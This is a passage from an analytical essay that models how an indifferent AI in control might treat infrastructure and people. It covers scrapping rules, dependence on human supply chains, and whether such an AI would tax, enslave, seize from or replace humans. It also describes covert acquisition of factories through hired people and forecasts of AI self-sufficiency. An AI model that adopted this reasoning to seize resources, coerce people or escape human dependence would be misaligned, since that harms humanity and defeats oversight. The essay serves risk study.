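where *b* is the output per worker on machines built in a given year and *w* is the current wage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers on the newest machines produce 100 units each, and that each year's machines are 3% more productive than the last. At a wage of 60 units, the oldest machines worth running are about 17 years old. At a wage of 80, they are less than eight years old. If machines improved by 30% a year instead, the limit at a wage of 60 would be about two years.

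The economist W. E. G. Salter used this reasoning in 1960 to explain why American industry was more productive than British industry. As Bardhan and Priale recount, he noted that the two countries' best plants were comparable, but Britain had many more plants using outdated methods. Higher wages had made such plants unprofitable sooner in America. Wages also rise as an economy grows, so an owner may eventually retire a machine that has not worn out. Diewert (2013) describes a model by Robert Solow and three colleagues in which the retirement date depends on rising wages.

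An old machine would take up the time of robots or people who could be working elsewhere, even if the AI paid no wages. That time is more valuable while robots are scarce, so the AI would first scrap the machines that need the most labor per unit of output.

Computers can be worth replacing before they wear out. Whelan (2002), in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*, studied why American businesses' computers lost value so quickly. Physical decay could not explain it, partly because much of the equipment came with contracts under which IBM repaired any wear. Whelan argues that computers need support, and that owners retire them once their output is worth less than the support costs. He cites an estimate that in 1998 firms spent $2.30 on technical staff and consultants for every dollar spent on hardware. In Solow's basic model, which has no such cost, owners never retire a working machine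 and instead assign less and less labour to it. An AI would have a similar reason to remove working chips from a data centre, since newer ones would make better use of the same electricity and cooling.

### A power station, year by year

Suppose the paperclip AI has an old power station and could build a new one that supplies the same amount of power. The numbers here are invented. The old station needs 13 units of fuel and upkeep a year. Its metal is worth 20 units after subtracting the resources needed to take it down, and its site would yield 1 unit a year in another use. A new station takes 100 units to build today and 3 units a year to run, including the use of its site. The amount needed to build one falls by 20% each year, and new stations do not wear out.

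The AI can replace the old station now or wait a year. Building now ties up the construction cost *K* for an extra year, which costs *rK*, and misses the 20% fall in price. If *m* is the old station's upkeep, *n* the new one's and *d* the yearly fall in construction cost, the AI keeps the old station while

*m* + *rM* + *g* ≤ *n* + (*r* + *d*)*K*.

At a 5% rate of return, the left-hand side is 13 + 1 + 1, or 15 units a year. At 70% it is 13 + 14 + 1, or 28. The right-hand side falls as construction becomes cheaper.

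| Years from now | Cost of building a new station | Yearly cost of a new station at 5% | Yearly cost of a new station at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 28.0 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 80 | 23.0 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 64 | 19.0 | 60.6 |
| 3 | 51 | 15.8 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 41 | 13.2 | 39.9 |
| 5 | 33 | 11.2 | 32.5 |
| 6 | 26 | 9.6 | 26.6 |

At an interest rate of 5%, the AI scraps the old station after four years, when a new one first costs less than 15 units a year. At 70%, it waits six years. An owner who mistakenly counted interest on the old station's original cost of 100 units as part of the cost of keeping it would scrap it after two years at 5% and immediately at 70%.

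A higher rate of return preserves the station for longer, even though it made the AI scrap the power line in the earlier example. The cases differ because the AI would have to build a replacement to keep getting the station's services if it scrapped it. At a high rate, the AI forgoes a large return by leaving 20 units of metal in the old station, but it would forgo even more by putting 100 units into a new one. The power line's services were worth only 10 units a year to the AI, so it took the metal and did without them.

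Fast growth therefore threatens assets that the AI can do without, and for a time protects the ones it would otherwise have to rebuild.

That protection depends on construction staying expensive. If the AI discovered how to build a new station for 20 units, it would scrap the old one at once at either rate. Binder's cheap plastic solar panels, if they worked, could be such a discovery. Ageing matters less. If the old station's upkeep rose by 1 unit every year, the AI would scrap it one year earlier in each case.

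The AI would also keep adding new capacity. If its industry doubled every year for ten years, everything it had inherited would make up at most about a thousandth of the total. It might still run a few old power stations by then, but losing them would hardly matter to it.

### Converting what is already there

An asset that is no longer useful in its present role can still be worth converting if that takes fewer resources than building something new. Suppose a disused car factory contains metal worth 20 units of resources, and converting it to make robots would take 30. Conversion then takes 50 units in total, counting the metal the AI could have salvaged. A new robot factory would take 100. If the two factories would perform equally well and their sites are equally valuable, the AI converts the old one.

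If the cost of new factories then fell by 20% a year, building one would become cheaper than converting an old one after four years. But by then the 30 units the AI had spent on the conversion would also be sunk, so it would keep using the converted factory until the upkeep and the interest on the metal exceeded the yearly cost of a new one. An early conversion can therefore keep a building in use for longer than its original design would suggest.

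Car factories are a realistic example of infrastructure worth keeping. Binder notes that humanoid robots use much the same parts as cars, including motors, batteries and sensors, and Epoch AI estimates that a robot factory produces about as many units per square foot as a car factory. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months, while building a new factory in most Western countries takes two years or more. At one doubling a year, a factory that opens after eight months is worth about two and a half times as much as an identical one opening after 24. Epoch AI sees less advantage in conversion in China, where a new factory can take as little as six to nine months. An AI that learned to build as quickly everywhere would have less reason to keep old factories.

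During the Second World War, growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year as car makers and others switched to military work. Synthetic rubber, by contrast, had almost no existing industry to convert, and Epoch AI reports that building one took four years, even with enormous government funding.

Many assets would need no conversion, because an AI needs electricity, metals and computing as much as people do. Others would be useful to it only because they keep its human workers alive. The entries in this table are judgements based on what each asset does, not measurements.

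| Asset | Use while people work for the AI | Use once machines do all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Carries power to industry | The same, until generating power on site costs less |
| Mines and ports | Supply and ship materials | The same, with machines in place of crews |
| Chip plants | Make processors | The same, until better plants replace them |
| Data centres | House the AI | Buildings, power and cooling stay while the chips change |
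| Water supply | Keeps workers alive and cools machines | Cooling and hydroelectric power |
| Housing | Shelters workers | Storage at best |
| Farms | Feed workers | Level, cleared land for solar panels |

Mines and ports are especially likely to survive. A mine shaft has almost no scrap value and few other valuable uses. A port's breakwaters and dredged channels are useful only where they are.

The case for keeping housing and farms is weaker because their value to the AI comes entirely from the workers they support. If the AI stopped needing those workers, it would have no use for houses, however well built. It would have even more reason to replace farms, since good farmland also tends to be easy to build on.

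### Preserving capital without preserving things

In the 1970s, economists who worried about oil and minerals running out asked whether an economy could preserve its wealth while using up the resources it depended on. Their results can seem to show that a patient owner conserves what it has.

Solow's *Intergenerational Equity and Exhaustible Resources* (1974) considers an economy with a fixed population and unchanging technology. A simple version of its production formula is

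*Q* = *AK*^*a* *R*^*b*,

where *Q* is yearly output, *A* is a constant, *K* now stands for all the machines and buildings in the economy, and *R* is the amount of a finite resource it uses that year. The exponents *a* and *b* measure how strongly output depends on each. Solow showed that people can consume a constant amount forever if *a* is greater than *b*, provided that machines do not wear out. As they accumulate machines, they need less and less of the resource.

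For example, suppose that *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, and that an economy with 100 units of machines produces 10 units a year, consuming 9 and investing 1 in more machines. After a century it has twice as many machines and can produce the same output using an eighth as much of the resource per year. Its total resource use over all future years is 50 times the first year's use, so a stock that would last 50 years at the initial rate can support the economy forever. Koopmans's planner had nothing to invest in, so could not do this with any finite stock.

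In *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* (1974), Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal found that in an economy like this one, a planner with any positive pure time preference eventually lets consumption fall toward zero, even though it could keep consumption constant. The planner gives too little weight to the distant future to sustain it.

Hartwick (1977), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, showed that an economy can keep consumption constant by investing all of its resource rents, meaning the value of the resources it uses up minus the cost of extracting them. In the example, the rents are a tenth of output, which equals the 1 unit a year that the economy invests. If the economy also extracts the resource efficiently, so that the rent per unit rises at the rate of return (Hotelling's rule), consumption never falls.

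Hartwick's rule preserves the total value of capital while the economy uses up its minerals, because the economy invests the value of those minerals in machines and lives off what the machines produce. *Investing Returns from Depleting Renewable Resource Stocks and Intergenerational Equity* (Hartwick, 1978) extended the result to forests and other renewable stocks. An owner can therefore follow the rule while felling a forest, as long as it invests the value of what it has lost.

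The results are also a poor guide to an AI in its growth phase. Asheim and Buchholz (2000), in *The Hartwick Rule*, point out that the rule applies only if technology is constant. The rule was also meant to treat generations of people fairly, which would not matter to an indifferent optimizer. A patient AI would normally invest far more than its resource rents while returns were high. Its total capital would grow quickly, but it could still melt down anything worth more as something else.

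A particular asset is safe only if other capital cannot do its job. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. Dasgupta and Heal showed that if it is above 1, the economy can eventually do without a finite resource. If it is below 1, each unit of the resource can yield only a limited output, however much machinery is used, so a finite stock yields a finite total. Solow's formula is the borderline case, with an elasticity of exactly 1.

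This is also the main disagreement between supporters of weak and strong sustainability. Weak sustainability requires each generation to pass on capital of at least the same total value, whether it consists of forests or factories. Strong sustainability requires each generation to preserve natural capital separately, or at least the parts that nothing else can replace, such as a stable climate. Supporters of the strong version usually doubt that factories can do what ecosystems do. Some also think we owe it to other species or to future people to leave nature intact.

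Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen (2003) show in *The Hartwick Rule* that the rule does not require machines to be able to replace nature, and argue that economists have often misread it on this point. For instance, an economy that depends on an irreplaceable forest could use only the yearly growth. It would then have no losses to make up for, so it would satisfy the rule without investing anything. They also show that following the rule for a while does not prove that an economy is sustainable.

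People cannot replace breathable air or fertile soil at any reasonable cost, but an AI that neither breathes nor eats might not need a replacement. It would practise strong sustainability only for things its goal required and it could not replace. At first, the most important of these might be the supply chain that produces its hardware.

### How long would an AI need human-run supply chains?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, proposed a test of self-sufficiency. An AI population passes if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build data centres to house them. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would also end its own existence.

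Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, uses two slightly different milestones. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can just barely keep it going without people, and parity when losing the people would do less damage than losing the AI. Adequacy in producing AI systems is close to bare self-sufficiency, and parity comes later.

| Forecast, all from 2026 | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
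| Cotra | Self-sufficiency | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Cotra, as reported by Redwood Research | Parity in producing AI systems | Median of mid-2032 |
| Redwood Research | Parity in producing AI systems and in winning wars | Median of late 2034 |
| Timothy B. Lee | Self-sufficiency | Under 10% within 20 years, median of 50 years, and a 10 to 20% chance of never |

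The late-2034 estimate comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Its milestone requires fully autonomous manufacturing but allows a short period to repurpose factories and robots. The forecast includes ordinary regulatory delays but mostly leaves out possible aggressive government action to slow AI.

Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, argued in a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, that physical technology spreads more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company that made them had since grown a great deal, but the robots were still uncommon. He expects that once there is a working humanoid prototype, it will take another 10 to 20 years to make robots cheap, durable and easy to repair, and to build at least 100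 million of them.

He also emphasized tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. A chip plant without its staff may therefore be worth much less to an AI than you would expect from its equipment.

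Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that more capable systems could recover it by experiment. She thinks poor control limits today's humanoid robots more than poor bodies do. Binder similarly argues that a capable AI could do a great deal with crude hands, since amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s.

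Much of the disagreement is about the last few tasks to be automated. Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, often in scattered places such as a mine in Chile or the crawl space under a building. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Both could be right, in which case an AI could have enormous industrial power and still depend on people.

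Robot production is another limit. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and considers output of 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. A robot working around the clock could cover three human shifts, so a few years of production at that rate might be enough to replace those people. But the robots would have to be skilled and reliable enough to do the work, and Lee doubts they soon will be. Epoch AI's projection leaves out robots that build other robots, which would speed up production.

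None of these forecasts assumes that an AI is already in control. Such an AI could ignore regulations and use every suitable factory to build robots, which would shorten the wait. But it might lose time if people resisted or sabotaged the work.

### Does dependence give an AI a lasting reason for restraint?

*Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (Neyer, 2022) argues that a misaligned AI's safest course may be to support humans, because they can maintain the hardware it depends on. Neyer had worked on the reliability of Google's data centres, where machines broke constantly and getting a robot to reseat an optical cable was very hard. The AI in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can never break down, but a real one would need spare parts from a worldwide network of suppliers, and it could not be sure which suppliers it could safely destroy. People already do this work, repair themselves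 and run on about 90 watts each.

In a second essay, *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, Neyer proposes watching for one warning sign, a fully automated data centre that can keep itself running without the global supply chain. Until one exists, he argues, an AI would take a serious risk by doing anything except sustaining the economy.

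Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that this is a good argument against killing everyone suddenly, but not against gradually automating their work. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, agreed that an AI would not destroy existing power plants until it had a better source of energy, but he expected it to build one and to quickly end its dependence on human-made chips. Under the scrapping rule, Neyer's critics think the cost of a replacement supply chain will keep falling, as it did for the power station. Neyer doubts it will fall far enough to make replacing people worthwhile.

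The AI might be able to manage alone for a while before it had completely replaced existing infrastructure. One reply to Neyer's second essay points out that the AI could stockpile spare drives and keep extra copies of its data. Fans and capacitors tend to fail before the silicon chips, which are the hardest parts to make. If such measures kept a data centre running for a decade, the AI would have that long to become self-sufficient.

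Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe in *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, how an AI might acquire factories and suppliers entirely under its control. It could hire people for small, unsuspicious tasks without any of them knowing about the others. An AI that already had effective control would not need the secrecy, but it could use human labour in the same way. It would then have a reason to keep people working on the factories and supply chains that would make their labour unnecessary.

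Neyer's argument is stronger about timing than about the final outcome. By Ord's figures, a 50-year delay would reduce what a patient AI with a linear goal could eventually reach by only about one part in 100 million. Such an AI would therefore keep human-run chip plants going for 50 years if that reduced its risk of a fatal breakdown by more than one in 100 million. By the same reasoning, it would hurry if relying on people were the greater danger. It would also have a strong reason to build a second supply chain as a backup, and each further backup would make the human-run one less important.

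An AI's dependence on people might not lead it to treat them well either. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares people's future relationship with AI to farm animals' relationship with humans, who breed and feed the animals because they need them. One commenter replied that humans also need battery hens, which would rather not live as they do. Ngo likewise observed that many rulers have met their need for cheap labour by enslaving people.

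The protection would also shrink before the AI became self-sufficient. Cotra and Lee agree that an AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces well before robots could do everything. Lee thinks this would take far more than a few thousand people, while Cotra considers thousands plausible. If she is right, a small number of coerced or willing workers could be enough, and the AI would already have no use for the houses, farms and waterworks that support everyone else.

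## Are people worth keeping for what they produce?

People, unlike forests, produce less when they expect to lose what they make. An owner who wants their output for many years has a reason to leave them part of it, even if it doesn't care about their welfare. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning in a model of an AI far stronger than people. He accepts some of the gloomiest assumptions in AI safety research: the AI gives no weight to human welfare, it always wants more resources, and eventually nobody can punish it. He then looks for conditions under which it would still not take everything.

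### Trading, taxing or seizing

In Thompson's example, the AI makes paperclips and wants zinc that people own. At first, governments are strong enough to punish theft. The AI would most like to steal the zinc unpunished, but it would rather buy it than face fines or lose its electricity. It therefore buys the zinc if it expects people to punish theft. People will punish a theft only if they would lose more by tolerating it than by punishing it, so the AI may still get away with small thefts.

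Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that equally strong AIs control the neighbouring regions. People can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. If the AI is patient enough, it responds by "skimming", which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay.

If there is only one AI, people have nowhere else to go. Thompson's argument for this case comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who in 1993 compared two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything a village has, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit controls the village and will collect again next year, so he takes a regular share and leaves the villagers a reason to plant crops. He may also protect them from other bandits, because he gets a share of whatever they produce. Olson called this stake in other people's output an "encompassing interest".

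Suppose the AI can seize everything now and get *S*. In each later period it gets only *s*, because people have lost their tools and their reason to produce. Alternatively, it can tax them and get *T* in every period, where *T* is less than *S* but more than *s*. Let *δ* be the AI's discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. Seizing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*) in total, and taxing is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*). Taxing is at least as good when

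*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

***δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.**

With invented values of 10 for *S*, 4 for *T* and 1 for *s*, the condition becomes 9*δ* ≥ 6. The AI taxes people if *δ* is at least 0.67 and seizes everything if *δ* is lower.

Thompson expects *δ* to be high because a digital AI can back itself up and has most of its existence ahead of it. These are good reasons to expect a low pure time preference, but the AI could also invest what it seized. If it earns a return *r* per period, a unit now is worth 1 + *r* units next period, so it should use *δ* = 1/(1 + *r*). At a return of 5% a year, *δ* is 0.95 and the AI taxes. If its industry doubles every year, *δ* is 0.5 and even a perfectly patient AI seizes everything. In this example, the AI switches from taxing to seizing at a return of 50%.

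Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, since these would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson uses his condition to argue that this could backfire, because a powerful AI with a short horizon would behave like a roving bandit. His warning applies only if such an AI gains power anyway.

People might not live well under a patient AI. Thompson treats slavery as another form of the encompassing interest, in which the AI would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that they raised long-run output. He concludes that the AI's self-interest would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty", but this protection would not extend to cruelty that made them produce more. But the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax rate, or to a legal process before it took anything, if this encouraged people to invest.

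In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc, so it has no reason to leave anything for next year. But it cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, so people can protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance, and people then deliver because it could otherwise take what they have. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's study of how producers in west central Africa traded with bandits shortly before colonial rule.

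The AI pays in advance if *βE* ≥ *I*, where *E* is what the zinc is worth to it, *I* is what it would earn by ignoring people and *β* is the weight it gives to results that come after the short wait for delivery. If *E* is 4 and *I* is 3, it pays when *β* is at least 0.75. People would not need to organize a strike to be paid in advance, since anyone who built up a surplus would lose it.

The argument depends on people being able to support themselves in the meantime. They need farmland and sunlight, which already exist and which the AI could take. Thompson's model of credit also leaves out the possibility that the AI forces people to work.

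He concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

### When machines can use the site

Thompson's result for the single AI depends on *s* being small. Once the AI has seized everything, nobody is left who can produce much. But the AI might bring in machines to do the work, or cover the land with solar panels. The extension below, which is not in Thompson's paper, allows for this.

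Let *R* be what the site earns per period once the AI has replaced the people on it. Since *R* takes the place of *s*, the AI now keeps people only if

*δ*(*S* − *R*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *R* is at least as large as *T*, no value of *δ* below 1 satisfies this condition. Seizing everything gives the AI more in the first period and at least as much in every later one, so even a very patient AI would not keep people for what they produce.

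Replacing *δ* with 1/(1 + *r*) turns the condition into a version of the holding rule:

*T* ≥ *r*(*S* − *T*) + *R*.

The AI keeps people while what it takes from them each period covers the interest on the extra amount it could seize today, plus what the site would earn without them. (As raw material, their bodies are worth too little to affect the result.)

Replacing people would also take resources, since the AI would have to clear the land and build the machines. Suppose this costs 8 units in the first period, and that *R* is 6. Seizing everything and replacing the people then gives the AI 2 units at first and 6 in each later period, while taxing gives it 4 every time. It prefers taxing if

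4/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2 + 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≤ 0.5. Patience now works against people, because a patient AI will accept one poor period in return for better ones afterwards.

An impatient AI would be no safer, because it could still seize everything without replacing anyone, and as before, it prefers that to taxing if *δ* is below 0.67. With these numbers, people do not survive at any discount factor. If replacing them took 20 units instead of 8, the AI would keep them when *δ* was between 0.67 and 0.875. The total value of each choice to the AI would be as follows.

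| Discount factor | Return per period | Tax people | Seize everything, then leave the site | Seize everything and replace people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 8 | 11 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 16 | 13 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 80 | 29 | 104 |

An AI keeps people for what they produce only if its returns are between about 14% and 50%. It replaces them if it grows slowly, and plunders them if its resources double every period.

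The real values would change over time. While robots are scarce, human labour might be worth so much that *T* far exceeds anything the site could earn without people. *R* would rise as machines learned to do more of the work. Based on the forecasts of self-sufficiency, that could take anywhere from a few years to forever.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for what people own. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People might then be able to pay it to stop, if both sides could define and enforce the deal cheaply enough. This idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Thompson adds that people would try harder to make such a deal if the harm was greater.

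To bargain with the AI, people would have to offer it something that it could neither take from them nor produce itself with fewer resources. If waste heat from its industry was making the Earth uninhabitable, people would give up everything they owned to stop the heating, but an AI with effective control could already take all of that. A self-sufficient AI might also want their land even if it had no use for their zinc.

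### Comparative advantage

Thompson argues that because of comparative advantage, people could still produce something worth taxing even if the AI were better at everything. The AI might make zinc more efficiently than people do, but its computing power could be worth even more in designing tiny machines or starships. In that case, the AI gains by leaving the zinc to people.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* explains the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

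| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, while Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each country ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, with less work than if it hadn't traded.

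Yudkowsky accepts all this but points out that the calculation assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26. Suppose, going beyond his example, that Freedonia could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's land. An indifferent Freedonia would take the land, even though the arithmetic of comparative advantage would still be correct. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more than their land to the Europeans.

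The larger partner also gains less from comparative advantage as it grows. If Freedonia grew a thousandfold, Sylvania could not make nearly enough hot dogs for it, so Freedonia would have to make most of its own. In a competitive market, the price of a hot dog would then settle at 2.25 buns, which is what Freedonia gives up to make one itself, and Sylvania would get all the benefit of the trade. An AI that dictated the terms could keep most of the benefit, but the total would still be tiny compared with its own output.

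In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result for an economy in which computers can do any job if they have enough processing power. Some work, such as producing energy and maintaining infrastructure, is essential to growth. The number of people is fixed, so the economy can keep growing only if machines do this work too. Output eventually becomes proportional to *Q* + *H*, where *Q* is total computing power and *H* is the computing power needed to do everything people do. Human work remains useful because it saves computing power, and wages approach the value of the computing power saved.

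Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, that all the world's computers can now manage about 10^21, and that they might eventually reach 10^54. If copying someone's work took as much computation as their brain performs, 8 billion people would be worth at least 80,000 times as much as today's computers. *Q* would have to double between 16 and 23 times to match that. After that, people's share of the total would shrink toward zero. This would happen sooner if an efficient program needed far less computation than a brain, as it might.

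For an AI in control, people's work is worth at most the resources the AI would need to copy it. The holding rule compares that worth with the resources needed to keep people, above all the land that grows their food. Solar panels on the roughly 200 square metres that feed one person could supply about 2,200 watts year-round. If land was scarce, the AI would keep a person only if they achieved more than machines could with that much power, after allowing for the resources that the panels and machines require.

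People could easily fail this test. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows why with a standard formula for output,

*Y* = *AL*^*a* *K*^*b*,

where *A* measures technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital such as factories and roads. If AI systems can do any job, building more of them adds to *L*. An extra worker then adds *aAL*^(*a*−1)*K*^*b* to output, which falls as *L* rises because *a* is less than 1. If *a* is 0.6, for example, and labour grows tenfold while capital and technology stay the same, an extra worker adds only 40% as much as before.

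Capital and technology would also grow, so Barnett thinks wages might rise for many years. But land and energy are limited, so *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9 and both labour and capital grow a thousandfold, wages halve unless technology makes up the difference. Technology cannot improve forever. Barnett calculates that growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses a one in three chance that wages will fall below what people need to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

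Barnett stresses that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, but this assumes that someone enforces their claims. If an AI indifferent to people were in control, it would have no reason to pay dividends to those whose work produced less than they consumed.

People might remain useful for longer because tasks that feel effortless to us, such as walking or picking things up, can take a great deal of computation. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds the paradox to Restrepo's framework and finds that essential physical work can remain human for a long time if automating it takes enough computing power. It stays human permanently only if machines can never do it or the supply of computing power stops growing.

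*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) simulates an economy of AI firms and fourteen people. When AI systems become cheap to copy, all fourteen people keep their jobs but lose some of the extra pay they earned from being scarce. When AI systems become much better at coordinating, some human coordinators lose their jobs, but all the specialists still have work. According to the paper, people remain worth employing if their pay reflects their productivity relative to AI and still covers what they could get elsewhere. People controlled by an AI could not go elsewhere, but the AI would still have to cover the cost of keeping them alive.

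### What happened to the horses

Working horses are the usual test of the claim that comparative advantage protects workers. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes that their number in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 (passage in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, The Geography of Transport Systems). Railways had long since taken over long-distance haulage, but horses still ploughed fields, worked in mines and pulled wagons over short distances. The internal combustion engine could do those jobs too, and by 1924 fewer than 2 million horses remained. Clark observes that every horse could have stayed in work at some wage, but that the wage would not have paid for its feed.

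The number of working horses on farms in England and Wales fell slowly, from nearly a million in 1910 to 549,000 in 1939. Breeding fell first, and in 1912 farms already had 19,000 fewer horses under a year old than in 1905. The cost of raising an adult horse had already been spent, so its work only had to cover its feed, while a foal's future work also had to cover the cost of rearing it.

The same reasoning applies to people, and much more strongly when returns are high. A commenter on *What about the horses?* estimates that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting up a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. If an AI's resources doubled every year, a unit spent on a newborn child would have to produce about a million units by the time the child was 20. Even an AI that badly needed human workers would therefore do better to use adults already alive, and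 it would have no economic reason to let them raise children.

People are in some ways in a stronger position than horses were when lorries replaced them, because people can change jobs and use new machines to do more. They can also resist, or bargain over their treatment. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes a simple model in which people can stay fully employed indefinitely, at wages they can live on, if technology that makes them more productive improves fast enough compared with technology that replaces them. In this model, human labour eventually becomes obsolete if the first kind improves by 1 to 2% a year and the second by more than 10%.

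But as *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes, people still keep horses largely for entertainment, although far fewer of them than before the car. An indifferent AI would have no such reason to keep people. Other horses kept their jobs for decades because engines were still expensive or unsuited to some kinds of work. People could hope for that kind of protection from an AI that valued them only for their labour.

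### What people could bargain for

An AI might also leave people alone because fighting them would take many resources or be dangerous. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs that might be able to defeat humanity but could not be sure of it. In his analysis, such an AI weighs what it would get by cooperating against its chances of winning and losing a fight. A weaker AI has less reason to fight because it is less likely to win.

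Suppose an AI values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and has an 80% chance of winning. If it always wants more resources, people would have to offer it more than 80 to keep the peace. But if 5 units were enough to achieve everything it wanted, it would do better with a guaranteed 5 than with an 80% chance of 100. Shulman therefore suggested building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy. He also suggested that people make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning.

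In April 2024 comments on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett argued that AIs would probably compromise with people because war is usually costlier and riskier than trade. He noted that economists generally model people and companies as indifferent to one another, yet these models do not usually predict war. In his view, the models still hold when one side is much stronger or has alien goals.

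Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* sets out the standard theory behind this claim, which the political scientist James Fearon developed in 1995. Two sides want the same resources. A war would destroy some of those resources, so there is always a way to divide the resources that would leave both sides better off than fighting. The sides fight anyway if they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

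The theory also limits how much people can ask for. If the pot is 100, the AI's chance of winning is *p* and a war would cost it *c*, the AI expects to get 100*p* − *c* by fighting. It will accept nothing less in a settlement, so people can get at most

100(1 − *p*) + *c*.

With a *p* of 0.8 and a *c* of 5, people can claim at most 25. If the AI is certain to win, they can claim at most 5, which is what the AI would lose by removing them. People's own losses do not raise this limit, because, as Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a conflict can cause heavy losses for people without doing so for the AI. Goldstein likewise restricts his analysis to AIs of roughly human power, observing that people who step on anthills do not have to think about strategy.

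*Agenda*, which proposes ways to trade with partly misaligned AIs, describes an AI that would almost certainly win a fight with people but offers them 0.1% of the reachable universe to avoid the small risk of losing. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates, that could be around four million galaxies. If the AI's goal is linear in resources, the offer is worthwhile only if its expected loss from fighting is at least 0.1% of everything it hopes to gain, counting both the risk of defeat and the resources the fight would use up or destroy. That expected loss might be much smaller for an AI that already has effective control.

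People would also need resources on Earth now, when the AI can make the best use of them. Even at Bangladesh's population density, they would occupy about 4% of the world's land, and farming currently uses about a third. An AI in its growth phase might promise people a distant galaxy but not the land that grows their food. The AI could remove people with little effort, since it would only have to take that land.

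People could try to deter the AI from acting against them by threatening to destroy power stations or chip plants. The threat would be most effective while the AI still depended on those facilities. But people might not be willing to carry out a threat that would also ruin their own lives, and the AI would have strong reason to build replacements they couldn't reach.

Both of Goldstein's obstacles to a deal could arise before the AI was in control. If the AI thought it had a 99% chance of winning a war and people thought the odds were even, each side would demand more than the other would grant. If they were dividing 100 units and each would lose 5 by fighting, the AI would insist on at least 94 and people on at least 45. The balance of power would also keep shifting toward the AI, so a deal that suited it this year might not suit it next year.

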